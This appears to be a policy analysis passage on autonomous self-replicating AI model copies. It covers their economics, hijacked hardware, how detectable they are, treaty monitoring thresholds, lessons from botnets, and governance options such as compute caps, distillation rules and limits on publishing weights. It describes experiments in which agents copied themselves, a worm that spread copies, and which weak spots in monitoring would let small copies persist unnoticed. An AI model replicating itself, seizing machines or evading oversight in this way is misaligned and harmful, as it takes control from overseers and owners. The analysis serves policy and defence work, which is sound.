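Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, treats replication as a break-even problem. If a GPU costs $1 an hour and an AI system can steadily earn more than that without help, it can rent a second GPU for another copy, and the number of copies grows exponentially. Segerie expects growth to level off eventually but thinks the copies could persist like an endemic virus. At November's prices, a small model would have to earn between $0.48 and $1.94 an hour to break even, and a lone copy of Kimi K3 would have to earn about $75 an hour.

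Sceptics reply that rogue copies would have to outbid everyone else who wants the hardware. Companies, and criminals with human staff, can run the same open model or a better one, so a rogue copy has nothing special to sell. Text from a small model on an A100 would have to sell for about $1 to $4.50 per million tokens to cover the hardware's rent, depending on cache size. A full Kimi K3 server covers its rent at about $3 per million tokens, and its output is much better. A small copy that needs 14 times as many tokens for the same work could not compete.

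Hardware is also scarce. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, published in May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that large groups of linked GPUs were hard to rent. A copy of a small model needs only one GPU, so this shortage affects it less, though high demand still raises the rent. More efficient use of chips has eased the pressure a little. In November, Epoch AI reported that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Such improvements would help both rogue copies and their competitors.

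The argument about outbidding assumes that copies rent their hardware and earn the money honestly. Fraud may pay better than selling text, and the campaigns that Puri simulated need very little computing power. Copies that steal hardware don't have to outbid anyone. Guan and colleagues stress that each additional machine costs their worm's operator nothing. The machine's owner pays for it, including about $110 a month in electricity for an H100, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A human thief might still prefer to mine cryptocurrency on the machine or sell access to it, but an autonomous copy whose only aim is to keep running would give up nothing it values by using the machine to run itself.

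Stolen hardware has a cost of a different kind, because owners eventually take it back. The number of copies stays level when new takeovers replace the machines lost:

new hosts needed per day = number of hosts ÷ average days before an owner removes the copy

If copies last ten days on average, a population of 1,000 needs 100 new hosts a day. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate, this would take about 300 attempts a day, or one every three days for each copy. Real servers are harder to break into than those in the experiment, so copies would need more attempts, but each has time for many. The population would occupy less than 0.01% of the 15 million data-centre GPUs. To hold 1% of those GPUs, or 150,000, copies would have to take over 15,000 new ones every day. Renting 150,000 A100s instead would cost over $200 million a month.

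The two sides are mostly arguing about different numbers of copies. The objection that legitimate users would outbid rogue copies is strong against the idea that the copies could control a large share of the world's computing power, but weak against the idea that a few thousand could keep running on stolen machines and the proceeds of fraud. People who expect such a population to last generally accept that it would stay small relative to legitimate users. Model size matters most for this smaller population, because a model that runs on one card can use more machines and needs to earn less to cover its costs.

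Under a training-compute cap, companies could no longer use their chips for the largest training runs. They might rent out the spare capacity, which would lower prices for everyone, including rogue copies. But growing demand for inference could absorb that capacity, and prices might hardly fall. The cap would also slow the progress of the best models more than that of small ones, so a small copy would lose less work to stronger competitors and have a better chance of earning enough to rent the chips it runs on.

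## Are copies of small models harder to find and shut down?

A running copy leaves traces. A large file arrives on a machine, a GPU becomes busy, the machine draws more power, somebody pays for it, and the copy connects to other computers. Most of these traces shrink as the model gets smaller, but whether that makes the copy harder to find depends on who is looking and what the machine normally does.

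### Moving the weights

A copy that runs on its own needs its weights on the new machine, and the size of the file determines how long the transfer takes:

transfer time = file size in bytes × 8 ÷ connection speed in bits per second

| Model | File size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, 4-bit | 14 GB | 19 minutes | 2 minutes | 11 seconds |
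| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, as Air and colleagues copied it | 119 GB | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| 2 trillion parameters, 4-bit | 1 TB | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 35 hours | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes |

Even the largest open model takes less than half an hour to copy between two data centres with a fast link, so a smaller file saves only minutes. The difference is much larger on slower connections, and many homes send data far more slowly than they receive it. At an upload speed of 20 Mbit/s, a home computer would need an hour and a half to send the smallest of these files and a week to send Kimi K3.

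The administrators of both machines can see the transfer if they keep records of network traffic. The network operators between them can see how much data passes and between which addresses. A transfer of 14 GB is smaller than the download of many video games, while 1.5 TB is more than most households use in a month. In some experiments by Air and colleagues, the agent downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine. The site's operator could also see that download, but many other people download the same popular models.

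After the transfer, a copy needs little bandwidth. If it wrote 60 tokens per second continuously, it would produce about 20 MB of text a day. Its searches for other machines and attempts to break into them may be more conspicuous, and using a smaller model doesn't reduce this activity. A less capable model may even attract more attention, because it fails more often. At a success rate of 33%, an agent needs an average of three attempts for each new copy, compared with 1.2 at 81%, the rate of Claude Opus 4.6 in the same experiments. Each failed attempt can leave error messages or crash a service, giving the target's owner a reason to investigate.

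### Signs on the machine and on the bill

The table compares a copy of the largest open model with a small copy, a 27-billion-parameter model quantized to 4 bits and running on a single gaming card.

| Sign | Small model | Kimi K3 | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory in use | 14 to 30 GB | More than 1,560 GB | The machine's owner |
| Power at full load | Up to 575 W | About 14 kW | The owner or data-centre operator |
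| Rent, if the copy rents its hardware | $350 to $530 a month | $54,400 a month | The cloud provider and the payment company |
| Attempts to break into other machines | Depends on skill, not size | Depends on skill, not size | The targets' owners and network operators |

A computer's owner is in the best position to notice a copy running on it. On a gaming computer, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up most of the graphics card's memory, so games run badly, and running the model makes the fans loud. An RTX 5090 running at full power for a month would use about 420 kilowatt-hours. That would cost $63 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and raise an average American home's electricity use by nearly half. But the bill may arrive weeks later, and the owner might blame something else.

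The same copy leaves more than half the memory free on an 80 GB data-centre GPU, so other programs may keep running, but more slowly. Kimi K3 would take up most of an eight-GPU server, and a company paying for that server would probably notice quickly that its own work no longer fits.

A cloud provider sees less of what happens inside a rented machine, but it knows which account rents the machine and how the customer pays, and it can switch the machine off at once. A copy that breaks into a server somebody else already rents needs no account or payment of its own, so account and payment details don't reveal it, whatever the model's size. The provider can still switch the server off, but it first needs a reason to suspect that server.

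### What treaty inspectors would see

Scher and colleagues set the draft treaty's monitoring limit at 16 H100s, or 1,280 GB of memory. That is enough to hold the weights of a model with about 2.5 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, not counting cache and other overhead. Almost every current open model is smaller than that.

| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Share of the 1,280 GB limit |
|---|---|---|
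| Qwen3.6-27B | 13.5 GB | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 61 GB | 5% |
| Chinese flagships scaled down to a cap of 10^24 FLOP | 185 to 290 GB | 14% to 23% |
| GLM-5.2 | 372 GB | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 800 GB | 63% |
| Kimi K3, as published | 1,560 GB | 122% |

A copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro could run on a standalone server with eight H200s, which the draft would leave unmonitored. A cap that reduced the model to a third of its size would therefore not change whether inspectors monitored the server running it. Kimi K3 is the exception, since a copy held entirely in GPU memory needs a covered cluster. If open models kept growing without a cap, more of them would need one too. A cap could then keep new models small enough to run outside covered clusters, although the older models would still be available.

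The limit applies to the chips in one place, whatever model runs on them. A small copy running on one GPU in a data centre with 10,000 others is inside a covered cluster, and the draft would require the operator to declare that site. An eight-B300 server exceeds the memory limit by itself, even if the copy on it uses only 1% of its memory. So a small model is outside the treaty's monitoring only if it runs on machines outside the declared sites.

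Even at a declared site, inspectors might not recognize a copy. Monitoring under the draft starts by establishing whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. An autonomous copy runs an existing model, which the draft allows. To identify it, somebody would have to find out who ordered the work, which would be easier for the site's operator or its customer than for a foreign inspector. The preparations for monitored sites also include devices that limit bandwidth. Under the same limit, Kimi K3 would take about 110 times as long to transfer as a 14 GB file, so these devices could contain large models better than small ones.

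Inspectors would have few tools outside declared sites. Scher and colleagues estimate how long it would take a government to register clusters of different sizes on its own territory, and which methods would help.

| H100-equivalents in one place | Time to register | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | 1 day | Satellite images, compulsory reports, sales records, inspections |
| 1,000 | 10 days | Compulsory reports, sales records, inspections, interviews |
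| 100 | 100 days | Compulsory reports, inspections, undercover operations, watching the black market |
| 16 | Into the second year | Compulsory reports, payments to owners, undercover operations, watching the black market |
| 1 | Never | None |

The last row partly reflects the rules, since the draft doesn't require anyone to register a single H100. But Scher and colleagues also say that finding clusters gets harder as they get smaller, and may become quite difficult below 100 chips. They think monitoring electricity use helps only with sites of at least 10,000 H100s, whose chips alone draw 7 megawatts. Ten thousand copies on separate machines with one H100 each would use as much power in total, but each chip would draw only 700 watts, and the total wouldn't be visible on any single power line.

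All these methods locate chips, so inspectors could use them to learn where a copy might run, but not whether one is running there. If somebody discovered a copy, authorities could still use a chip register to find out whom to contact about similar machines nearby. A government enforcing a cap would already have better records of large computers than any government has today, and these could also help against autonomous copies, though they would contain little about home computers.

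### Where size matters: from rented servers to private machines

Reducing a model's size matters most when it makes the model small enough to run outside data centres. A model cut from 800 GB to 200 GB needs fewer GPUs, but still needs data-centre GPUs or rare workstation cards. Cutting a 60 GB model to 15 GB lets it run on gaming cards in private homes. The threshold for running on gaming cards is about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits. The scaled-down Chinese flagships in the table above would still be at least five times too large.

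Below that threshold, more people must cooperate to remove the copies. Ten security departments can switch off all of 1,000 copies running on servers rented from ten cloud companies. If the copies run on 1,000 home computers instead, authorities have to reach 1,000 owners, most of whom have no security staff and some of whom live in countries that won't help. An internet provider can disconnect a customer, but the customer then loses internet access too, and a copy with its own weights keeps running offline.

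The draft treaty would hardly apply to these machines. It asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, and an RTX 5090 has less than half the computing capacity of an H100. Measured by memory, 40 of these cards in one building would just reach the cluster limit, and each card could hold its own copy of a 27-billion-parameter model.

Private machines would give copies only limited protection, because gaming computers are much less reliable than data-centre GPUs and home internet connections are slow.

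Checks on cloud customers would affect only rented machines. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that train large AI models. It had not put the rule into force by the end of 2025. The identity check would apply to any renter, so being small would not help a copy avoid it. The reporting duty would apply to training, so an autonomous copy that only runs a finished model would not trigger it.

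Rules about chip location are also at an early stage. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have location verification. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-centre customers check where their chips are. Scher and colleagues note that owners of existing chips can decline such updates, and that a determined government could probably defeat the protections on current chips. They expect location tracking to work better against individuals and companies. They cite an estimate that fully secure versions would take two to five years to develop, while weaker ones could be ready in months.

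Both measures are meant to stop chip smuggling, and a chip's location doesn't show what the chip is running. If a copy breaks into a computer in Ohio, the chip will still report its location correctly, and that report won't reveal the copy.

### Would anybody notice?

Researchers disagree about how easy copies would be to detect. Hintze argues that today's large models are so expensive to store and run that it would be easy to detect one spreading covertly, but adds that better hardware and algorithms could change this. Hintze didn't test detection. Because the argument relies on the cost of large models, it also implies that small ones would be harder to detect.

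Air and colleagues are more pessimistic, even about a model that needs two H100s. They agree that a copy leaves signs, including large file transfers, unusual GPU activity, new programs that run models, and network scans. But companies that work with AI move large models between servers all the time. The agents in the experiments also transferred files and set up copies differently from run to run, so a defender couldn't look for one pattern. And a successful replication took only 30 to 60 minutes, much less than most organizations need to discover an intrusion.

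That study didn't measure detection either, since nobody was trying to find the copies. The results from more than 1,000 runs show what signs an agent produces, but not how often a security team would recognize them.

The two views are partly about different machines. A 119 GB transfer and a busy GPU are normal on an AI company's servers, but a 14 GB transfer followed by days of heavy GPU use would be strange on an accountant's office computer. However, somebody is usually responsible for servers, and the AI company is more likely than the accountant to have people and software watching its machines. A small model can run on either kind of computer, whereas a large one can run only on servers.

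Hintze's view seems right for Kimi K3 on machines whose owners don't normally run AI models. It is less convincing for servers rented for AI work, where a copy of almost any size could pass for a customer's project. The best clue on those servers may be that nobody in the company can say who started the copy.

### How long intrusions last

Air and colleagues compare the speed of replication with the median time companies take to detect an intrusion, which was ten days in the security company Mandiant's report for 2024. Mandiant's newer report, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), puts the median at 14 days for the cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Organizations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases, compared with 43% in 2024.

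Some intruders stay hidden much longer. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers who had infiltrated companies. Intrusions that used the BRICKSTORM backdoor lasted nearly 400 days. Many organizations delete their logs after 90 days, so when they discover one of these intrusions, they can no longer find out how the intruder got in.

None of these cases closely matches an autonomous copy. Spies try to do very little on the machines they control, while a working copy keeps a GPU busy. BRICKSTORM also runs on network appliances that ordinary security software can't monitor, and these have too little storage for a useful model's weights. Complete copies of even small models therefore won't fit where intruders have lasted longest. However, a copy doesn't have to reveal itself, as a ransomware gang does when it demands payment. The statistics also leave out intrusions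 that nobody found.

Copies can persist much more easily if owners take longer to remove them. If owners removed copies after 14 days on average, a population of 1,000 would need 71 new hosts a day to stay the same size, which would take about 215 attempts a day at a success rate of 33%. If copies lasted 122 days on average, eight new hosts and 25 attempts a day would be enough. These calculations treat Mandiant's medians as averages. The real averages are probably higher because a few intrusions last very long.

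Even 14 days may be too slow to stop the early spread. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested reached half of the machines on an undefended network in about five days.

Removing the copy is also not enough if the weakness that let it in remains. Kutscher reports that attackers now start exploiting a software flaw an average of one week before its patch comes out. An owner who cleans a machine during that week may see it infected again.

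### What happened to earlier botnets and worms

Defenders have decades of experience with programs that spread by themselves and with botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Their record is mixed.

| Program | Scale | What defenders did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker (2008) | 9 to 15 million computers in January 2009 | Blocked the internet addresses it used to fetch instructions | About 400,000 computers were still infected in 2015 |
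| Gameover Zeus (2011) | 500,000 to a million computers | Took over its communications in June 2014 | The network collapsed, and criminals released a new version within weeks |
| Mirai (2016) | About 600,000 cameras, routers and similar devices | Arrested its creators | Others built variants from its published code |
| Emotet (2014) | Hundreds of thousands of computers or more | Seized its control servers in January 2021 and sent infected machines an update that removed it | It returned in November 2021 |

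Police did best against botnets that depended on communication with their operators. When police took control of Emotet's servers, they could remove the program from computers whose owners knew nothing about it. Gameover Zeus had no single control server, because infected computers passed instructions to each other, but investigators took over those exchanges too.

A copy that has its own weights and instructions doesn't need an operator, so there may be no control channel to seize. Conficker is the better comparison because, after defenders stopped its creators from using it, the program stayed on hundreds of thousands of machines until their owners cleaned or replaced them. Before the worm appeared, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it first used, but many owners never installed the patch.

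However, Conficker was a tiny program that a computer's owner could easily overlook. A model copy takes up at least 14 GB and slows down an expensive graphics card, so the owner has more reason to remove it. This favors defenders, but less so as models get smaller.

A worm like the one Guan and colleagues built would be easier to disrupt, because the copies that run only the harness depend on GPU hosts, much as Emotet depended on its servers. The copies also exchanged information, which might give police a way into the network. A smaller model would make the worm harder to disrupt, since more of the infected machines could serve as GPU hosts.

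Copies of a model of any size could return after being removed, as Mirai did. Restarting a device removed Mirai from memory, but unprotected devices soon became infected again. Arresting its creators didn't help either once the code was public. The weights of open models are also public, so anyone could start again with the same model after a successful clean-up.

### Plans for an emergency

Governments seem poorly prepared to find and remove AI agents at scale. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times with different groups. Participants played senior American security officials during a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through computers worldwide.

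While they didn't know who was behind the attack, the participants disagreed on how to respond, because the right action against China would be wrong against terrorists or an AI system. They wanted a plan to identify, track and shut down infected systems, and said the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry one out. They also said the government would depend on the owners and operators of affected networks for information. That would be a bigger problem with small models, because more of the owners would be private individuals with little information to give.

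Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by that stage. But the agents' very wide spread was a premise of the scenario, so the exercise provides little evidence of how likely such spread is. It is better evidence of what officials would lack if it happened.

Another RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examined three drastic measures the United States could take quickly and alone if a rogue AI system had spread around the world and threatened human survival. Vermeer found none of them reliable.

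One way to shut down copies is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would produce electromagnetic pulses that can destroy electronics on the ground. A single explosion gives a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack and strike back. Buildings also provide protection, and a windowless one with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold.

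The number of explosions needed depends on where the copies are. Vermeer assumes that enough weapons would be available to target a short list of sites, such as all the data centres in one country. Reaching 10% of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Copies of a large model would have to be at sites on such a list, while copies of a small one could be anywhere people own gaming computers. Small models would therefore be harder to eliminate even with this extreme method, which few people would consider acceptable against models of either size.

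The United States could also try to shut down the internet by interfering with its routing or address systems, or by physically disconnecting important equipment. Vermeer expects this to slow an AI system's spread and coordination, but the internet has many alternative routes, and hospitals, banks and the emergency response itself depend on it. Copies with their own weights could keep running on machines that were cut off.

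The third measure is to release specialized AI programs that hunt down the rogue system. They could act more selectively than a pulse or a shutdown, but they don't exist yet, might not work against a sophisticated system, and could themselves get out of control.

Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres or isolating parts of a network. These measures would matter most against a few thousand copies, a much smaller problem than the catastrophe in the study. They work best where an operator can act. An operator can cut power to a server within minutes, but there is no comparable way to shut off graphics cards in private homes without cutting off whole neighbourhoods.

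RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that AI developers prepare fast and flexible containment measures, that governments improve the protection of model weights, and that companies, governments and countries coordinate better. Containment by the developer and secure weights could help with a closed model that runs on the developer's own servers, but they come too late once a model's weights have been openly released, whatever its size.

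## Which rules in an agreement would reach small models?

Once copies of a small model are running on home computers, governments have few good ways to remove them. An agreement could apply earlier, when a developer trains a model, adapts it or publishes its weights. But the draft treaty's main limits apply to large training runs and large sets of chips, and running a finished small model requires neither.

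In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Training advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and models that developers can train below the threshold must not be dangerous. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published the draft treaty.

Capable small models threaten the second condition. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would fit under a cap of 10^24 FLOP in about two years at the slow end of that range, or seven months at the fast end.

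Whether small models have already broken the condition depends on what counts as dangerous. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B probably took less than 10^24 FLOP to train, and it copied itself in 13% of runs against deliberately weak servers. Barnett's definition requires more than self-copying. A model is catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm or substantially help to build a model that could, or if somebody could modify it to do either. Barnett also says that some self-copying systems might spread widely but be far from able to cause large-scale harm. So the draft cap would allow models that can replicate, but nobody has shown that copies of such models could cause a catastrophe.

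### A lower cap

The obvious response to better algorithms is to keep lowering the cap on training compute. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the head of the coalition's technical body can lower it immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it.

A cap of 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^24 would cut the compute-optimal size from 91 to 29 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. Models trained under the lower cap would be less capable, by about two years of progress at the rate the drafters assume. Each copy would be cheaper to host, but newly trained small models would take longer to become good at replicating.

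The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall, because sixteen H100s could reach 10^23 FLOP in about five months. Governments would have to monitor any set of more than one or two H100s to make an illegal run take as long as it would under the draft cap. Scher and colleagues already expect a limit of sixteen to be hard to enforce, though they think the coalition might have to lower it to eight.

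A lower cap would also stop harmless work. With approval, developers could train models like the two Japanese LLM-jp-4 models under the draft cap, but not under a cap ten times lower.

The drafters' alternative is to slow algorithmic progress by restricting research. Their list covers training methods that need far less compute, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips. Compression isn't on the list. It lets an existing model run in less memory without making it more capable. Negotiators who wanted to keep large models off cheap hardware would have to add it, and that would hurt everyone who uses compression to save money and electricity.

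### Counting the teacher's compute

The draft counts only operations that adjust a model's own parameters. If a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, the larger model's compute doesn't count.

Under European Union guidelines from July 2025, the compute total for a distilled or quantized model includes the compute used to create the original model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The total also includes compute used to generate synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. These totals determine a developer's legal duties but don't ban any model. New York's amended RAISE Act uses a simpler rule, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls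 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An earlier version of the bill also covered models distilled from frontier models at a cost above $5 million.

The effect of a hard cap would depend on which part of the teacher's compute counts. Training DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student on DeepSeek-R1's output took 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, and generating that output took roughly 3 × 10^20. Together they come to about a tenth of what the draft allows without a report. If the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 also counts, the total rises to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the cap.

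A rule that counts the teacher's training would therefore bar developers from distilling any model trained above the cap, including all the best current ones. It would probably hold back small models more than any other rule on new training. *SERA* (2026), a study of coding agents, notes that a student's performance is largely limited by its teacher's, although Bao and colleagues trained students that outperformed smaller teachers. The rule would also remove much of the reason to distill, because Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training is more efficient when the teacher's training is counted.

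Counting a teacher model's compute toward its students' totals is difficult, though. In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), the teacher generates each dataset once and students of several sizes train on it. Regulators could count the teacher's full compute toward every student or divide it among them. DeepSeek made six students from DeepSeek-R1, and an equal split would assign each one less than 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is under the cap. Dividing the compute would therefore reward a developer for making more small models. Developers also throw away much of the synthetic text they generate, so the compute used to generate it is a poor measure of what the student learned. And a company that trains on answers from a rival's closed model usually can't find out how much compute went into that model.

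A fixed multiplier would avoid this tracing. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe four general ways to make a model more capable without its training compute crossing a threshold: fine-tuning, reusing an earlier model (which includes distillation), enlarging an existing model, and using more compute at inference. For reuse, they recommend that regulators account for a saving of up to about tenfold. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a distilled model could then use only 10^23 FLOP of its own training compute. That is strict, since Epoch AI doubts that distillation saves as much as tenfold.

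Enforcement would be hardest for the smallest runs. The draft requires developers to hand over their training data and use only approved techniques for runs above 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors could check that data for a teacher model's output. A run like DeepSeek's falls well below that level.

American lawmakers have instead tried to restrict access to teacher models. The *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced in August, is meant to stop foreign adversaries from extracting the abilities of American models. A House committee has unanimously advanced a similar bill, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The think tank supports such a law, partly because distilled models may keep a frontier model's abilities but lose its safeguards. However, it considers the House bill's definition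 of extraction too broad. Neither approach would do much about open-weight teachers such as Kimi K3, which anyone can download.

### A limit on post-training

A post-training limit can restrict changes to existing models, including those with public weights. The draft sets the same limit, 10^23 FLOP, for old models of every size. That is about 1% of the compute estimated for Kimi K3's original training and about 15% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Pistillo and Villalobos would start counting fine-tuning toward a model's total at 15%, because general performance improves measurably (by about 2%) at around 14% of the original compute. The draft's limit therefore keeps large models well below this level but lets the smallest ones reach it. A limit set as a percentage of the original compute would treat all sizes alike, but at 15% it would allow Kimi K3 more than 10^24 FLOP of further training.

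Narrow skills need much less compute than general ones. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model became far better at mathematics with less than 1% of the compute the draft limit allows. Replication mostly takes skills in hacking and system administration, which a developer could train in the same way. A limit low enough to prevent such training would also stop a hospital or a small company from adapting a model to its own work. The draft's limit would mainly block very long reinforcement learning runs and the further training of old models on trillions of tokens.

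### A memory limit for unmonitored chips

The draft defines a covered cluster by memory as well as speed. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) explains why speed alone isn't enough. Rahman, also at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulated a developer who splits a forbidden training run among many sites, each too small to register. Each site trains its own copy of the model and periodically exchanges compressed updates with the others over an ordinary internet connection. This wastes some compute because the copies drift apart between exchanges.

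The simulation allowed each site the computing speed of 16 H100s and gave the developer about two years. Hardware costing $1.6 million was enough to exceed the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP, and $31 million was enough to reach 10^25 FLOP. These figures are rough because Rahman estimated the efficiency losses from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, and the largest real run of this kind produced a model of about 73 billion parameters with 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

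Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. A site using them could stay under a limit on speed and still have 4,000 GB of memory, which is enough to train a model of about 240 billion parameters. A memory limit of 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s, would reduce this to about 91 billion. A developer would then need about five times as many sites for a model of equal quality, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more.

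Training a model takes far more memory than running it, because the chips also have to store the pending changes to each parameter and other working data. Rahman's figures imply about 14 bytes per parameter for training, compared with half a byte for running at 4 bits. The table applies this ratio to models of different sizes.

| Model | Memory to train | Memory to run at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, dense | 380 GB | 14 GB |
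| 35B-A3B | 490 GB | 18 GB |
| 91 billion parameters, dense | 1,280 GB | 46 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion) | 4,000 GB | 142 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro scaled down to the draft cap (510 billion) | 7,200 GB | 255 GB |

The memory limit would therefore restrict secret training strongly but autonomous copies only weakly. It would make a large sparse model hard to train in secret, because the chips must store all its experts, but every model in the table could run on an unmonitored server. To prevent people from running a 27-billion-parameter model, the limit would have to be below the memory of a gaming card.

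Rahman expects the rule to burden few people, because workstations and eight-H100 servers (640 GB) stay below the limit. More servers will exceed it as chips gain memory, and a server with eight B300s already does.

Rahman also recommends chip registers, surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. A developer with dozens of secret sites needs many suppliers and employees, any of whom could report it. An autonomous copy running on a stolen graphics card has no suppliers or employees who could do so.

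### Restrictions on publishing weights

Running an autonomous copy of a model requires its weights, and publishing the weights makes them available to everyone. The draft's article on training sets no conditions for publishing the models it allows. A stricter agreement could require developers to keep new models on guarded servers, or require the models to pass a test before release.

A rule against publishing model weights would do more to limit autonomous copies than most limits on training. Before a new model could spread, someone would have to steal its weights, or the model would have to copy them out itself. The rule might also lead developers to build larger models, since a company that can't publish its model has less reason to make it small enough to run on a gaming graphics card.

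Theft is a greater problem for small models, because a 14 GB file is much easier to smuggle out than a 1.5 TB one. A government also can't confirm that a leak is over. Barnett calls verifiably deleting weights an unsolved problem, because training leaves many copies on different chips, and a developer that deleted them all couldn't prove it to a rival country. If only a few people had received the weights, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but they could hardly be sure they had succeeded.

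A release rule would also not affect models that are already public, which would remain the best small models for some time. The rule would start to matter when new models became clearly better at replicating than old models with new post-training.

Restricting open models would harm people who use them because nobody else controls them. Researchers study their parameters, companies run them on confidential files, and countries without a leading laboratory build on them. A test before release would preserve more of these benefits than a ban, provided the test worked well.

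### Duties on people who run models

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists 20 mechanisms for governing AI while it is running. Fifteen build on techniques that major providers already use. Providers count the tokens in each request, link requests to customer accounts, limit how fast a customer can use a model, and can cut customers off. Other mechanisms are less mature. For example, cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer still needs research, and no provider that Ansari examined measures power use per request.

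Ansari assessed each mechanism against twelve kinds of opponent, with three levels of skill in each of four roles: the developer, the company that runs the model for others, the user, and anyone who fine-tunes it. No mechanism is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model, but controls outside it, such as account checks, can survive. A second rater scored seven of the mechanisms for readiness and agreed exactly on five, so the ratings are reasonably consistent, but only one person rated the other mechanisms.

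These ratings assume a commercial provider, and Ansari treats open-weight models on local hardware as a gap in coverage. Token counts and usage limits don't affect a copy that has its own weights. If the copy rents a server, the cloud company can still act. But if it runs on a hijacked gaming computer, none of the fifteen mechanisms lets anyone control it.

Duties on providers could even make small models more popular. Someone who doesn't want a company to record their requests can run a model at home, and only small models fit on home hardware.

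The alternative is to monitor the chips themselves. Barnett describes two ways to do this, detecting forbidden work and verifying that chips run only approved models. Governments would have to apply such checks to every set of chips that could run a dangerous model. That would mean inspecting data centres and server rooms if the model needs eight B300s, and private homes if it needs 14 GB.

### Capability tests instead of compute counts

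A rule based on what a model can do would restrict equally capable small and large models in the same way, which would avoid the main weakness of compute limits. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer such a rule, but they chose compute because anyone can estimate how many operations a training run will use before it starts. Nobody can reliably predict the model's abilities at that stage.

Regulators could test a model after training and use the result to decide whether the developer may publish the weights. The test would come too late to prevent the model from existing, but for autonomous copies the decision about publishing matters more. Regulators could adapt the experiments by Air and colleagues, giving the model a good harness and measuring how often it produces a working copy.

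The result would apply only to the model and software tested. A better harness might raise the success rate, and somebody could fine-tune the published weights after the test. Testers would therefore have to fine-tune the model themselves and leave a wide safety margin. Barnett warns more generally that current benchmarks often miss important abilities and are hard to translate into levels of risk.

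The number of small models is another difficulty. Few companies can train a model with 10^25 FLOP, but Puri's study alone included more than 5,000 open models, and people make new variants every day. An agency could test the original models and perhaps the most popular variants.

Combining the two approaches would keep the workload manageable. Under the draft, the technical body can test any model from a declared training run and use the results to revise the thresholds. Since developers must declare runs above 10^22 FLOP, it could test nearly all newly trained models with tens of billions of parameters. The European Union also combines the two, but differently. Its law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but Technology's Legal Edge explains that a developer can contest this and that the European Commission can designate models below the threshold.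 Regulators could therefore act on an unusually capable small model.

### Where the rules conflict

A compute cap and a memory limit favor different designs. The cap counts only active parameters, so a developer can add experts without using more of its allowance, while the memory limit counts every parameter the chips have to hold. Under the draft, a developer at a monitored site may use as much memory as it likes, and has good reason to build a large sparse model. A developer in hiding has to fit the model into 1,280 GB per site and would probably build a compact one, which would also escape the tests and release rules that apply to declared models. The memory limit makes secret training more expensive, but any model that secret developers still produce is more likely to suit cheap hardware.

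Rules on further training conflict in a similar way. Counting the teacher's compute removes an advantage that mostly benefits small models, so it makes large ones relatively more attractive. The post-training limit favors small models, because they can train on more text with the same number of operations.

A tighter cap also gives developers more reason to replace training compute with inference compute. Regulators therefore need to know more about how people run models, and they know least about models that people run at home.

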